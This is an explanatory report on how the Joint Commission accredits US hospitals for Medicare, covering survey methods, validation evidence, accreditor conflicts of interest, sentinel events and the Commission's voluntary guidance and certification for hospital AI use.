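# The Joint Commission's hospital accreditation and its use as a model for accrediting AI

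## How private accreditation admits a hospital to Medicare

The Joint Commission is a private, nonprofit organization, founded in 1951, that inspects and accredits hospitals and other health care facilities in the United States. The Joint Commission (2025) reports that it evaluates more than 23,000 organizations and programs. Its accreditation decisions carry legal weight because of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. A hospital can collect Medicare payments only if it meets federal health and safety rules called the Conditions of Participation, and federal law allows a private inspection to serve as proof that it does. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, approves the private inspectors, which it calls accrediting organizations. Some proposals for overseeing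 AI developers are modeled on this arrangement.

### From a professional club to a federal statute

The American College of Surgeons ran the earlier program, which held hospitals to minimum standards. On December 15, 1951, the American College of Physicians, the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and the Canadian Medical Association joined the surgeons to found the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals. (The Canadian association left in 1959 to start its own program.) The Commission aimed higher, at the best care a hospital could realistically achieve. *Memo on The Joint Commission* (Alpert, Li and Ham, 2022) says it did so because most hospitals already met the minimum and because stricter standards would make the Commission the one that others followed.

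When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it let hospitals qualify largely through accreditation by the Commission, a private body run by doctors and hospitals. Section 1865 of the Social Security Act named the Commission, as older text in the Social Security Administration's *Compilation of the Social Security Laws* shows. A hospital with its accreditation automatically counted as meeting most of the federal requirements. Any other accreditor needed the approval of the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who could also withdraw that approval. Alpert and colleagues add that Medicare's requirements for hospitals could not be higher than the Commission's own.

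Congress partly reversed this in 1972, as the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Effect of accreditation* records. Hospitals had to let the Commission release their surveys (its on-site inspections) to the government, and the law allowed for standards that the Secretary issued. Most important, the government could now inspect accredited hospitals itself, and a hospital no longer counted as compliant if the government found significant deficiencies there. In 1989 Congress dropped the requirement that the finding come from one of these government inspections.

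The Commission's automatic standing lasted until the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008, which removed its name from section 1865 and gave it 24 months to apply for approval as other accreditors did. CMS first approved its hospital program on July 15, 2010. The country's dominant hospital inspector had needed no federal approval for the previous 45 years. The statute still names the American Osteopathic Association, but this no longer gives it any privilege.

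### Licenses, certificates and deemed status

Five kinds of approval are easy to mix up, partly because "certification" has two meanings.

| Approval | Who gives it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| State license | The state | Whether the hospital may operate |
| Medicare certification | CMS | Whether the hospital may take part in Medicare |
| Accreditation | A private organization | Whether the hospital meets that organization's standards |
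| Deemed status | CMS, on an approved accreditor's recommendation | Whether accreditation stands in for a routine state survey |
| Voluntary certification | A private organization | Whether one service, such as spine surgery, meets extra standards |

Accreditation brings deemed status only if it is granted under a program that CMS has approved. Accreditors generally also sell accreditation outside such programs, which does not count for Medicare. The Joint Commission, for example, accredits skilled nursing facilities, but CMS does not take that accreditation into account.

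A hospital can qualify for Medicare without private accreditation. Under section 1864 of the Social Security Act, state survey agencies inspect facilities by agreement with the federal government and report whether they comply with Medicare's requirements. CMS then decides whether to certify them. A hospital that passes has a state license and Medicare certification but no accreditation or deemed status. It can bill Medicare exactly as an accredited hospital can.

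A state team investigating a complaint or checking the accreditor's work may find a condition-level deficiency at an accredited hospital with deemed status, meaning that the hospital fails to comply with a whole Condition of Participation. Once CMS notifies the hospital, section 1865(c) removes the presumption that it complies, and it can no longer offer a private inspection as proof. The hospital keeps its accreditation unless the Joint Commission withdraws it, and its license unless the state acts. It also stays in Medicare for the time being, but like any unaccredited hospital, it must satisfy the government directly or risk losing its Medicare agreement.

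### The path to deemed status

Before its accreditation can admit hospitals to Medicare, an accreditor needs CMS's approval, which it must get separately for each type of facility. It has to show that its standards meet or exceed Medicare's and that its surveys are comparable to those of the state agencies. CMS also reviews its finances, the training of its surveyors and its ability to supply data, and observes its surveys. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), the agency must publish a notice within 60 days of a complete application, take public comments for at least 30 days, and decide within 210 days. Approval lasts at most six years, and first approvals generally last four. In July 2020, CMS approved the Joint Commission's hospital program for two years.

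The government has most of its discretion when it decides whether to approve an accreditor's program. Once CMS has found that the program demonstrates compliance, under the U.S. Code it "shall treat" the hospitals that pass as meeting the conditions. CMS keeps some discretion over individual cases, because its staff read every report on a first-time Medicare survey and can regrade a finding as more serious and refuse certification.

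The hospital then applies to an approved accreditor and pays its fee. The application describes the hospital's size and services, and the Joint Commission uses it to decide how many surveyors to send and for how long. After they have inspected, each failure against a Medicare rule gets one of three grades, which CMS defines in CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a rule that tightens its supervision of accreditors:

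- A standard-level deficiency means that the hospital falls short on some part of a condition, but not severely.
- A condition-level deficiency substantially limits the hospital's capacity to give adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety. A single failed standard can be enough if the failure is bad enough.
- Immediate jeopardy is a condition-level failure that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, harm, impairment or death, and that the hospital must act on at once.

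The first two differ in manner and degree, so the surveyor has to judge which applies. One outdated drug on a pharmacy shelf would probably receive the lower grade, but a pharmacy with no working system for removing outdated drugs might receive the higher one.

A hospital seeking deemed status for the first time must comply with every condition. If the surveyors find even one condition-level deficiency, the accreditor must deny accreditation. The hospital then files a plan of correction, fixes the problems and goes through a second survey. Once the hospital passes, the accreditor recommends deemed status and CMS grants it, as set out in the eCFR's *General rules for a CMS-approved accreditation program for providers and suppliers*. Accreditation lasts up to three years, and the accreditor must return unannounced within 36 months.

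Section 1875 requires the health secretary to study the accreditors continually and report to Congress every year. The main evidence has been the validation survey, in which a state team inspects a hospital within 60 days of the accreditor and CMS compares the findings. Section 1865(b) forbids the government to publish a hospital's accreditation survey unless the survey relates to an enforcement action, so a patient choosing a hospital generally cannot get its report from CMS.

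### What a surveyor looks at

The survey team arrives unannounced, with some exceptions, and no earlier than 7:45 a.m. It includes at least one nurse and a specialist in the Life Safety Code, the fire safety standard for buildings. The surveyors first ask to see the hospital's license and check that the hospital has at least two inpatients, because with fewer it may not meet Medicare's definition of a hospital.

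Most of a survey consists of what the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* calls tracers. A surveyor picks a current patient and follows that patient's care from department to department. The surveyor watches procedures such as a dressing change or a tube feeding, reads the patient's record, and questions the patient and the staff who provide direct care. The sample is 10 percent of the average daily census, but at least 30 inpatient records (20 for small general hospitals), and it includes at least one patient from each nursing unit. A hospital averaging 400 inpatients a day would therefore have about 40 records reviewed, and one averaging 200 would have 30.

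Surveyors ask staff short, practical questions, such as what they would do if they smelled smoke. Other sessions cover personnel files, the medical staff's credentials, infection control, emergency plans and the hospital's own performance data. The Life Safety surveyor inspects the building and may look above the ceilings and into pipe shafts. The team covers riskier areas more fully. It visits every place where the hospital gives anesthesia or moderate to deep sedation, but in a hospital with six similar medical and surgical units, it has to visit only one unless something there concerns the team.

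The accreditation survey checks whether a hospital has sound procedures and follows them while surveyors are present. In the patient care chapter of the standards, the most common finding in hospitals between May 2024 and May 2025 was improper food storage, with 516 citations, followed by problems with resuscitation equipment (496) and failures to reassess patients' pain (455), according to the Joint Commission's training webinar *Accreditation 360* (2025). Some of these lapses could kill a patient, while others are housekeeping matters. The Commission plots each of its own findings on a grid by how likely it is to hurt someone and how widespread it is, but the position on the grid does not affect the accreditation decision.

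### The 2026 rewrite of the standards

In January 2026 the Commission introduced what it described as the biggest change to its accreditation process since 1965. It announced the removal of 714 hospital requirements, on top of 400 cuts announced in 2023. *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Katten, gives a slightly different reduction of 777, from 1,551 standards to 774. By either count, the Commission removed about half of its requirements. The new manual identifies the requirements that come from Medicare's conditions and groups the rest, including the Commission's older patient safety goals, under 14 headings called National Performance Goals. In July 2025 the Commission also put its standards online, where anyone can search them.

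The cut was less drastic than it sounds. In the webinar, the Joint Commission told hospitals that the method and structure of the survey "remain unchanged", and that a hospital in compliance before the rewrite would still be in compliance after it. The Joint Commission moved or merged many requirements. It moved rules on preventing falls, managing pain and handing patients over between staff from the patient care chapter to the National Performance Goals. It stopped listing others separately because a requirement in Medicare's own wording already covered them.

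The Commission did drop some requirements, including one for a nursing assessment within 24 hours and one on testing obstetric patients for certain communicable diseases, because both had become established practice. But a practice may be universal partly because inspectors ask about it, and nobody will know for a few years whether hospitals will keep these up.

The rewrite makes it much easier to see how much of the Commission's inspection comes from federal rules and how much the Commission added, but it doesn't change the basic character of accreditation. The Commission says it wants to shift from observing structure and process to measuring outcomes, but it attached that aim to new voluntary certifications, which hospitals don't need for Medicare payment. The certifications cover maternity care, hip and knee surgery, spine surgery and cardiovascular procedures.

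### How voluntary the scheme is

CMS's *Accreditation of Medicare Certified Providers & Suppliers* states that accreditation is voluntary and that a hospital can drop or change its accreditor without affecting its ability to bill. Still, 3,503 of the 4,272 hospitals in Medicare (82 percent) participated through deemed status in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021. CMS published these figures only in September 2025 and plans to cover 2022 through 2024 in its next report.

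One reason hospitals choose accreditation is that state agencies must put nursing home inspections, complaints and several other duties ahead of first surveys of facilities that could use an accreditor instead. A new hospital that insists on a state survey may wait a long time before it can bill Medicare, and CMS attributes the growth in deemed facilities partly to these priorities. Alpert and colleagues also found that in most states, Joint Commission accreditation satisfies the survey requirement for a license, so a hospital can use one inspection for both Medicare and licensing. California generally does not accept accreditation for licensing, and New Jersey sends its own surveyors.

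Private accreditation can fairly be called "close to compulsory" for a new general hospital that depends on Medicare. The law requires an inspection, which need not be private, but a private one is available soonest. The description is less fair for other hospitals. Among critical access hospitals, the small and mostly rural hospitals that Medicare counts separately, only 33 percent had deemed status in the same year. The other two thirds relied on state inspections to stay in Medicare.

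Hospitals that sought accreditation in fiscal year 2021 could choose among four accreditors, but most chose the Joint Commission. It held 2,922 of the 3,509 hospital accreditations, a total that counts a few hospitals twice because they had two accreditors. DNV, which began in Norway in 1864 setting standards for ship insurers, had 392. The Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality, a membership body made up mainly of hospitals, had 115, and the Accreditation Commission for Health Care, which had taken over the old osteopathic program, had 80. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul* puts the Joint Commission's share at more than 80 percent of American hospitals. CMS's numbers support that figure only as a share of accreditations (83 percent). The Joint Commission accredited about 68 percent of all hospitals in Medicare's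 main hospital category.

Hospitals appear to use the choice they have. In fiscal year 2021, DNV carried out 42 first-time hospital surveys and the Joint Commission carried out 35, although DNV accredited less than a seventh as many hospitals. That year, 59 hospitals withdrew from the Joint Commission and 5 withdrew from DNV. These figures are not a count of hospitals that switched, because a hospital having its first survey may be new or may have come from a state agency or a competitor, and the pandemic disrupted that year's surveys.

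## How well accreditors find danger, and who pays them

Hospitals choose their accreditor and pay its fees, which gives the accreditor some reason to be lenient. This conflict of interest is a separate issue from whether accreditors notice serious deficiencies, and both are separate from whether patients do better in accredited hospitals. An inspector with no financial ties can still miss a blocked fire exit, and a hospital with serious violations can still have a low death rate. Critics often overlook these distinctions and conclude from the conflict of interest alone that accreditation doesn't protect patients. There is fairly strong evidence that accreditors miss serious deficiencies, but only weak evidence that accreditation improves outcomes. Nobody seems to have measured how much the conflict of interest changes survey results.

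### How often accreditors miss serious deficiencies

The government tested accreditors mainly through validation surveys, in which a state team reinspected a hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's survey, without knowing what the accreditor had found. If the state team cited a condition-level deficiency and the accreditor had cited nothing comparable, CMS counted the accreditor's survey as disparate. The disparity rate is the number of disparate surveys divided by the number of validation surveys.

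In fiscal year 2019, state teams carried out 88 validation surveys at hospitals that the Joint Commission had just inspected. They found condition-level deficiencies in 43 of the surveys, and in 37 of those the Commission had missed at least one. The disparity rate was therefore 37/88, or 42 percent.

That denominator includes 45 hospitals where the state found nothing serious, so there was nothing for the Commission to miss. At the 43 hospitals where the state found serious problems, the Commission had missed some of them at 37, or 86 percent. The choice of denominator matters even more when comparing types of facility. The last column below is calculated from CMS's counts for fiscal year 2019.

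| Facilities | Validation surveys | State found serious deficiencies | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed, where the state found any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission hospitals | 88 | 43 | 37 | 42% | 86% |
| Hospitals, all accreditors | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Ambulatory surgery centers | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

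The disparity rate was about five times lower for home health agencies than for hospitals because states found fewer serious deficiencies at the agencies, not because accreditors inspected them better. These agencies treat patients at home and have no hospital building to inspect.

A survey counts as disparate if the Commission missed even one serious deficiency, whatever else its surveyors caught, so the 86 percent is not the share of serious deficiencies it missed. In fiscal year 2020, for example, the Commission's disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals was 100 percent across five surveys, although it had matched some of the state's findings at all five.

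Counting individual citations gives a milder result. The four conditions that states cited most often at hospitals in 2019 were the physical environment (53 citations, of which accreditors missed 24), infection control (17, missed 11), patients' rights (16, missed 10) and the governing body (13, missed 7). In total, accreditors missed 52 of these 99 citations. CMS also counts matches generously, giving an accreditor credit if it noticed the problem but graded it as minor.

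Building problems make up a large share of accreditors' misses. Of the 67 hospitals where states found condition-level deficiencies in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, 48 had failed the physical environment condition, mostly on fire safety. But in 2019 the Commission's disparity rate was higher for health and safety (31 percent) than for the physical environment (23 percent), which weakens the common defense that the misses mostly concern sprinklers and fire doors. Working back from those percentages, about 27 of its 37 disparate surveys involved a missed health and safety deficiency, and only about 10 involved building deficiencies alone. The pattern reversed in the shortened 2020 sample, to 8 percent for health and safety and 35 percent for the physical environment, but that sample had only 26 hospitals.

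The 60-day gap is a more serious problem for the method. CMS assumes that every deficiency the state found already existed when the accreditor visited. A hole in a smoke barrier probably did, but a lapse in infection control might have been new. The gap also inflates the 86 percent because hospitals repair what their accreditor cites, so the deficiencies that remain when the state arrives are disproportionately ones the accreditor missed. The true miss rate is probably lower than both the 86 percent and the 52 out of 99 suggest. CMS also treats the state's findings as correct and makes no adjustment for deficiencies that the accreditor caught and the state overlooked.

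The samples were small, too. For the Commission's hospitals in 2019, there was about one validation survey for every 12 surveys the Commission carried out, a sampling fraction of 0.08. Even if those 88 hospitals were a random sample, the margin of error on the 42 percent would be about 10 percentage points. DNV's rate of 43 percent came from three disparate surveys out of seven, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 80 percent. CMS calculates no rate from fewer than five surveys, so the other two hospital accreditors had none in either year. Small samples make the disparity rate less reliable without pushing it in either direction, so CMS is mistaken when it says they lead to higher rates.

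Even allowing for these problems, the record does not look good. CMS says disparity rates have been above an acceptable level for most types of facility since fiscal year 2000, and it describes recent years as "virtual stagnation".

### Years without a check

CMS suspended validation surveys on March 4, 2020, because of the pandemic, and carried out none in fiscal year 2021. It had also been scoring accreditors on performance measures, such as whether they sent the right letters on time. Accreditors' average scores on the measures that CMS retired in 2020 ranged from 85 to 99 percent, while they were missing serious deficiencies at two in five of the hospitals that states rechecked. CMS recognized that the measures were administrative and did not assess the quality of inspections. It dropped the last one in July 2020 and had no replacement in fiscal year 2021.

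State teams kept investigating complaints. From fiscal year 2019 through 2021, they cited 1,210 condition-level deficiencies at accredited hospitals, most often for patients' rights (388), nursing services (206) and infection control (144). Complaints evidently lead inspectors to different problems than routine full surveys do.

CMS resumed checking accreditors in fiscal year 2024, using a different method that it had piloted in 2018 and 2019. Observers accompany the accreditor's team and score the surveyors' skill, knowledge and performance, and no state team inspects the hospital afterward. This eliminates the 60-day gap and one of the two inspections. However, surveyors now know someone is grading them, and nobody independently checks what they overlooked.

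Accreditors seldom deny hospitals accreditation. In fiscal year 2021, the Joint Commission reported 4 denials, against 913 first-time and renewal surveys of hospitals. DNV reported 13, against 167 surveys. DNV's larger share of first-time surveys may explain part of the difference, because a single condition-level deficiency in a first-time survey requires a denial. CMS warns that the number of denials may be a "false low" across accreditors. In some reports, CMS staff found that surveyors had graded a deficiency as less serious than their own notes indicated.

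### Whether patients do better

A missed deficiency matters mainly if it leads to harm, so it would help to know whether patients fare better in accredited hospitals. The largest study is *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018). It compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies surveyed, using the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 and over.

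For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 percent of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 percent at state-surveyed hospitals. That difference was not statistically significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. For six types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4 percent in both groups. Accredited hospitals had somewhat fewer readmissions among medical patients (22.4 against 23.2 percent), while patients rated the state-surveyed hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its competitors.

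These findings don't show that inspections are ineffective, because both groups of hospitals were inspected against the same federal conditions. Lam and colleagues tested whether private inspectors get better results than public ones, and found little sign that they do. Almost no American hospital can afford to give up Medicare, so there is no good comparison group of uninspected hospitals.

An earlier study, *Hospital performance trends on national quality measures and the association with Joint Commission accreditation* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), was more favorable to the Commission. It followed hospitals from 2004 to 2008 on 16 measures of care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Accredited hospitals improved more, and by 2008 they were more likely to perform at a high level on 13 of the 16. Most of the authors worked for the Joint Commission, though that doesn't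 make the results wrong. The measures mostly recorded whether patients got recommended treatments, not whether they survived. The accredited hospitals were also ahead at the start, which suggests that they differed in ways unrelated to the later surveys.

A 2026 comparison of hospitals accredited by DNV with those accredited by the Joint Commission found a difference on one of 24 outcomes. Chance alone would produce about that many, since 24 tests of identical hospitals at the usual 5 percent threshold would show 1.2 differences on average. The two accreditors may be equally good or equally useless, and comparing them with each other can't show which.

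In all of these studies, hospitals chose whether to seek accreditation and from whom, which weakens the comparisons. Hospitals that rely on state surveys are more often small and rural. Researchers can adjust for size, location and how sick the patients are, but not for differences they can't observe, such as how seriously management takes safety.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena avoided this problem in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2017) by comparing each hospital with itself. Hospitals don't know exactly when the Joint Commission will arrive, so patients admitted during a survey week should be much like those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Across 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, 7.03 percent of Medicare patients admitted in survey weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the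 surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one death for every 800 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points.

This is the best evidence that inspection affects whether patients live, but the effect is small, the researchers could not identify what hospitals did differently, and the gain did not last beyond the visit. If hospitals are safer while surveyors are in the building, surveyors don't see the conditions patients face the rest of the time, which could be one reason they miss problems.

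### Who pays the inspector

The basic conflict of interest is that the hospital is the customer, and can take its business elsewhere if it dislikes the result.

Several accreditors also sell consulting to the hospitals they accredit. CMS says this consulting includes reviewing a hospital's policies, training its staff and running mock surveys, in which consultants simulate an inspection and write up what they find. In September 2017, the Wall Street Journal published Stephanie Armour's investigation "Watchdog Awards Hospitals Seal of Approval Even After Problems Emerge", which questioned how well accreditors performed and how open they were about their surveys, and pointed to the potential conflict between inspecting hospitals and advising them. CMS opened an inquiry in response, and in December 2018 it asked the public for comments.

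CMS received 128 comments, which split about evenly on whether accreditors that also sell consulting have a conflict of interest. Those who saw no conflict were mainly accreditors and the facilities that used their consultants. They argued that accreditors know their own standards best, that showing hospitals how to comply makes patients safer, that the income is not significant, and that internal firewalls keep consultants away from surveyors. Many added that CMS's own firewall policy was adequate, though CMS had no such policy.

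The critics pointed out that an accreditor might overlook deficiencies at a client's hospital to make its consulting look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more of it. To the claim that hospitals need the advice, CMS replied that they can buy it from independent consultants, who don't decide whether a hospital is accredited.

CMS asked commenters for evidence for or against a link between buying consulting and getting preferential treatment. Its summary of the replies describes opinions on both sides but no data. However, CMS had recently found two surveyors who also worked for a facility that their accreditor was inspecting. One held an administrative job at a rehabilitation facility, and the accreditor had not told CMS. In a fact sheet, CMS (2026) also lists as a concern that some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare had terminated them over quality and safety.

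### The 2026 rule

CMS proposed tighter rules in February 2024 and published the final version on June 16, 2026 (91 FR 36370). The rules take effect on June 16, 2027. CMS expects them to cost about $2.6 million a year, according to *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

CMS restricted consulting but did not ban it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility it accredits before the first survey, during the last 12 months of the 36-month accreditation period, or in response to a complaint about the facility. A CMS press release (2026) lists mock surveys among the services that accreditors can no longer provide before a first survey or in the year before a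 renewal.

That leaves the first 24 months after each survey for consulting. CMS argues that advice does the most good then, because the findings are fresh and the hospital has time to make lasting changes instead of quick fixes. The argument is reasonable, but an accreditor can still cite a deficiency, charge the hospital for help correcting it, and later inspect the correction. CMS had warned that hospitals might expect an accreditor to show on the next survey that its consulting had worked. A 12-month gap weakens that expectation but doesn't remove it, and the hospital still chooses and pays its accreditor.

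CMS also barred accreditors' owners, surveyors and other employees from taking part in surveying any facility in which they or their immediate family have an interest. CMS had planned to collect a declaration of interests from every surveyor each year, but settled for having accreditors keep the declarations and provide them on request and when they apply for approval. Its fact sheet does not list board members among the people barred, although CMS noted that most have ties to facilities their organization accredits, often as senior executives.

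Accreditors must now arrive without notice. Surveys were already supposed to be unannounced, but some accreditors gave hospitals up to an hour's warning or let them list "blackout" dates when they preferred not to be surveyed. Some facilities told CMS that they could guess the date because the accreditor came in the same week or month every cycle or contacted them about a payment shortly beforehand. The American Hospital Association, one of the Joint Commission's founders, asked CMS to keep same-day notice and a limited number of blackout dates. Other commenters worried about impostors posing as surveyors, and one said that 24 hours was too short to change a survey's result. CMS replied that a hospital could bring in extra staff or clean up in that time, and that staff can check surveyors' credentials at the door. It adopted its no-notice definition unchanged. Given what Barnett and colleagues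 found, hospitals will still behave better than usual during an unannounced survey, but the improvement won't begin before the surveyors arrive.

Accreditors must also use Medicare's conditions as their minimum standards, but may add stricter requirements. The AHA supported this change. Letting accreditors write their own equivalent standards had made it harder to compare different inspectors' findings.

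The last major change is to how CMS measures accreditors. The 2024 proposal replaced the single disparity rate with two, an outcome rate and a process rate. Under the final rule, CMS will score accreditors through direct observation surveys, and those with unacceptable scores must submit a public correction plan. They will have 10 business days to submit it, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*.

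Publicity may embarrass an accreditor into improving. Losing CMS's approval is a stronger threat, but CMS has been very reluctant to withdraw it. From fiscal year 2011 through 2021, CMS ruled on 43 applications from accreditors to renew their programs and approved all of them in full, without a probationary period.

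## Sentinel events and the Commission's guidance on hospital AI

Surveyors look for hazards that might hurt someone. When a patient has died or suffered serious harm, the hospital investigates itself under a separate process that the Joint Commission has had since 1996. A hospital would also use this process if an AI tool contributed to a death. The Commission began publishing advice on hospital AI in 2025 and launched a certification in 2026, but both are voluntary.

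### What counts as a sentinel event

The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines a sentinel event as a patient safety event that reaches a patient and results in death, permanent harm of any severity, or severe harm of any duration. Harm that comes mainly from the natural course of an illness does not count. Some events count even without serious injury, such as surgery on the wrong patient, the abduction of a patient or the sexual assault of a staff member. The Commission publishes separate editions of the policy for different kinds of care, and the 2026 home care and telehealth editions use the same definition as its *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), which covers mostly hospital events.

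The Joint Commission's *Comprehensive Accreditation Manual for Hospitals* (2024) defines a patient safety event as one that harmed or could have harmed a patient, and an adverse event as one that caused harm. A near miss is an event that someone caught before it reached the patient. A medical error is a mistake in care, whatever its result.

Suppose a nurse draws up ten times the prescribed dose of a blood thinner. If a colleague notices in time, the nurse has made an error and the hospital has had a near miss. If the patient gets the drug and bruises, that is an adverse event, and if the patient bleeds to death, it is a sentinel event. An adverse event can also happen without an error, as when a patient with no known allergies reacts badly to a correctly prescribed antibiotic. If that patient dies, the death can still be a sentinel event, because the current definition does not require that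 the death was preventable.

### What the hospital must do

The hospital first stabilizes the patient, tells the patient and family what happened, and supports the family and the staff involved. It notifies its leaders and starts investigating immediately.

The hospital then conducts what the policy calls a comprehensive systematic analysis, usually a root cause analysis. This is a structured inquiry into why the hospital's systems allowed the event, rather than who made the mistake. In the telehealth edition, the Joint Commission recommends that investigators never treat a human error or a broken procedure as a root cause, and instead look for what led to it. If a nurse picked up the wrong vial, for example, the investigators should ask why two similar vials were in the same drawer and why nothing else in the process caught the mix-up.

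Hospitals may not always find the underlying causes. In the 2024 data, failure to follow policies was the most common contributing factor for both falls and wrong surgeries. The data include contributing factors of every kind, so this doesn't prove that the investigations stopped there. But the Commission tells investigators to look for the causes behind this sort of answer.

The hospital then writes a corrective action plan with a timeline. The Commission suggests ranking possible fixes with a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that rates changes to equipment or process above retraining staff. Finally, the hospital carries out the plan and measures whether it worked.

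The hospital has 45 business days (about nine weeks) from the event, or from when it learned of the event, to finish the analysis and the plan. If it reported the event to the Commission, it also submits both by then, and a patient safety specialist reviews them with the hospital's leaders. Having a sentinel event does not affect accreditation, but failing to submit an analysis within a further 45 days might.

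### Voluntary reporting and what it does to the statistics

Accredited hospitals must investigate every sentinel event, but they do not have to report any of them to the Commission. Some secondary sources get this wrong, possibly because more than 30 states and the District of Columbia have their own statutes, regulations or policies on reporting serious events. A hospital may therefore have to report a death to its state even though it does not have to report it to the Commission.

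Few accredited organizations report sentinel events. In a webinar, the Joint Commission (2026) said that it received 1,529 reports in 2025, from about 5 percent of the more than 20,000 organizations it accredits. Roughly 1,000 organizations therefore filed an average of about 1.5 reports each, and about 19,000 filed none. It is very unlikely that none of those 19,000 had a sentinel event.

The Commission's database therefore cannot show how common any kind of harm is, or whether it is increasing. Reported falls rose from 173 in 2020 to 776 in 2024, when they made up 49 percent of all reports. Patients may have fallen more often, or a few diligent hospitals may have started reporting their falls. The Commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency or trends, and says it cannot use the data to benchmark hospitals. The reports are more useful as case studies, because they show how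 particular failures happen.

The Commission has two main ways of protecting hospitals that report sentinel events. It removes identifying details before adding a case to its database, and it keeps the reports away from the surveyors who inspect hospitals. The Commission tells surveyors not to search for sentinel events or ask about reported ones. They check that the hospital has a process and can cite it for not completing an analysis on time, but they don't judge the quality of the analysis. If a hospital doesn't report an event, the Commission will probably never review the hospital's investigation. But if someone complains about a serious unreported event, the Commission may send a team.

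Hospitals can also report confidentially to Patient Safety Organizations, federally listed bodies that collect and analyze such reports. The Commission acknowledges that some hospitals that use these organizations don't want to report to it as well.

### The 2027 list

In January 2027 the Commission will adopt the list of 28 serious reportable events maintained by the National Quality Forum, an affiliated nonprofit that develops measures of health care quality. The Commission will also keep three events of its own, covering homicide, sexual assault and physical assault of staff. Reporting to the Commission will stay voluntary, according to the National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

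The new definition will also require a sentinel event to be clearly tied to a patient encounter, serious and "largely preventable", meaning that accepted standards of care would probably have avoided it. Nineteen of the 28 events will count only if they cause serious harm, while the other nine will count whatever the outcome, including near misses.

The Commission says this is not a new standard, because 13 of the events are already on its list and the other 15 already meet its definition, but the details appear to contradict that. From 2027, wheeling a steel oxygen tank into an MRI scanner room will be a sentinel event even if nobody gets hurt. The current list has no such event, and the current general definition requires serious harm to a patient. Conversely, the unforeseeable antibiotic death described above would probably no longer count as a sentinel event.

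### The 2025 guidance on AI

In June 2025 the Commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which the Joint Commission (2025) describes as a nonprofit founded by clinicians. They released their guidance on September 17, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, a news item from a society of hospital engineers. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* covers tools for diagnosis and treatment, but also for scheduling, billing and note-taking. It is for organizations that use AI, and does not tell developers how to build it. Its seven elements are:

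1. Policies and a governance structure, with a technically competent person in charge and regular updates to the board.
2. Patient privacy and transparency, including telling patients when AI directly affects their care, where appropriate.
3. Data security, including encryption and limits on what vendors may do with patient data.
4. Ongoing monitoring of quality.
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events.
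6. Assessment of risk and bias.
7. Education and training for staff.

The guidance covers local validation, which means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients, under both monitoring and bias. Local validation matters because a model that works well in one hospital can work badly in another. For example, a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate may have been trained on data from a teaching hospital where staff draw blood every few hours. It would have much less data to work with in a hospital that draws blood once a day. The guidance recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, which populations they checked for bias, and whether they will validate or adjust it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. It also recommends that hospitals then check for bias in their own data before deployment and continue afterward.

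Monitoring has to continue because vendors update their software and, as patients change, the data going into a model can drift away from the data it learned from. The guidance recommends comparing outputs with known values, tracking outcomes, building a dashboard and agreeing with vendors on who does the monitoring. It also recommends checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. But it gives no minimum accuracy, sample size or testing interval, so two hospitals could follow it and do very different amounts of testing.

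The guidance recommends that hospitals treat an AI tool's unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update like any other patient safety event. Staff should record these events internally, and the hospital should share them, without identifying itself or its patients, with an independent organization that can look for patterns. The hospital could use a Patient Safety Organization, the Commission's sentinel event process or a registry that CHAI was planning, and it should use the Food and Drug Administration's channels if the tool is a regulated medical device.

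Shared reports could reveal a fault that no single hospital would recognize. For example, three hospitals might each see one odd failure after the same update. The Commission and CHAI argue that voluntary reporting lets hospitals learn this way without regulation that could hold back innovation. But the Commission has asked for voluntary reports of deaths and serious injuries for 30 years, and about 5 percent of its organizations sent one last year. There is little reason to expect more reports about AI, since staff may not realize that a tool was at fault.

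### The 2026 certification

CHAI turned the guidance into a set of governance playbooks in 2026, with help from more than 100 health care organizations. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the playbooks cover eight topics, including risk assessment and managing outside vendors. The Commission launched its certification in June, the week after CHAI released the playbooks.

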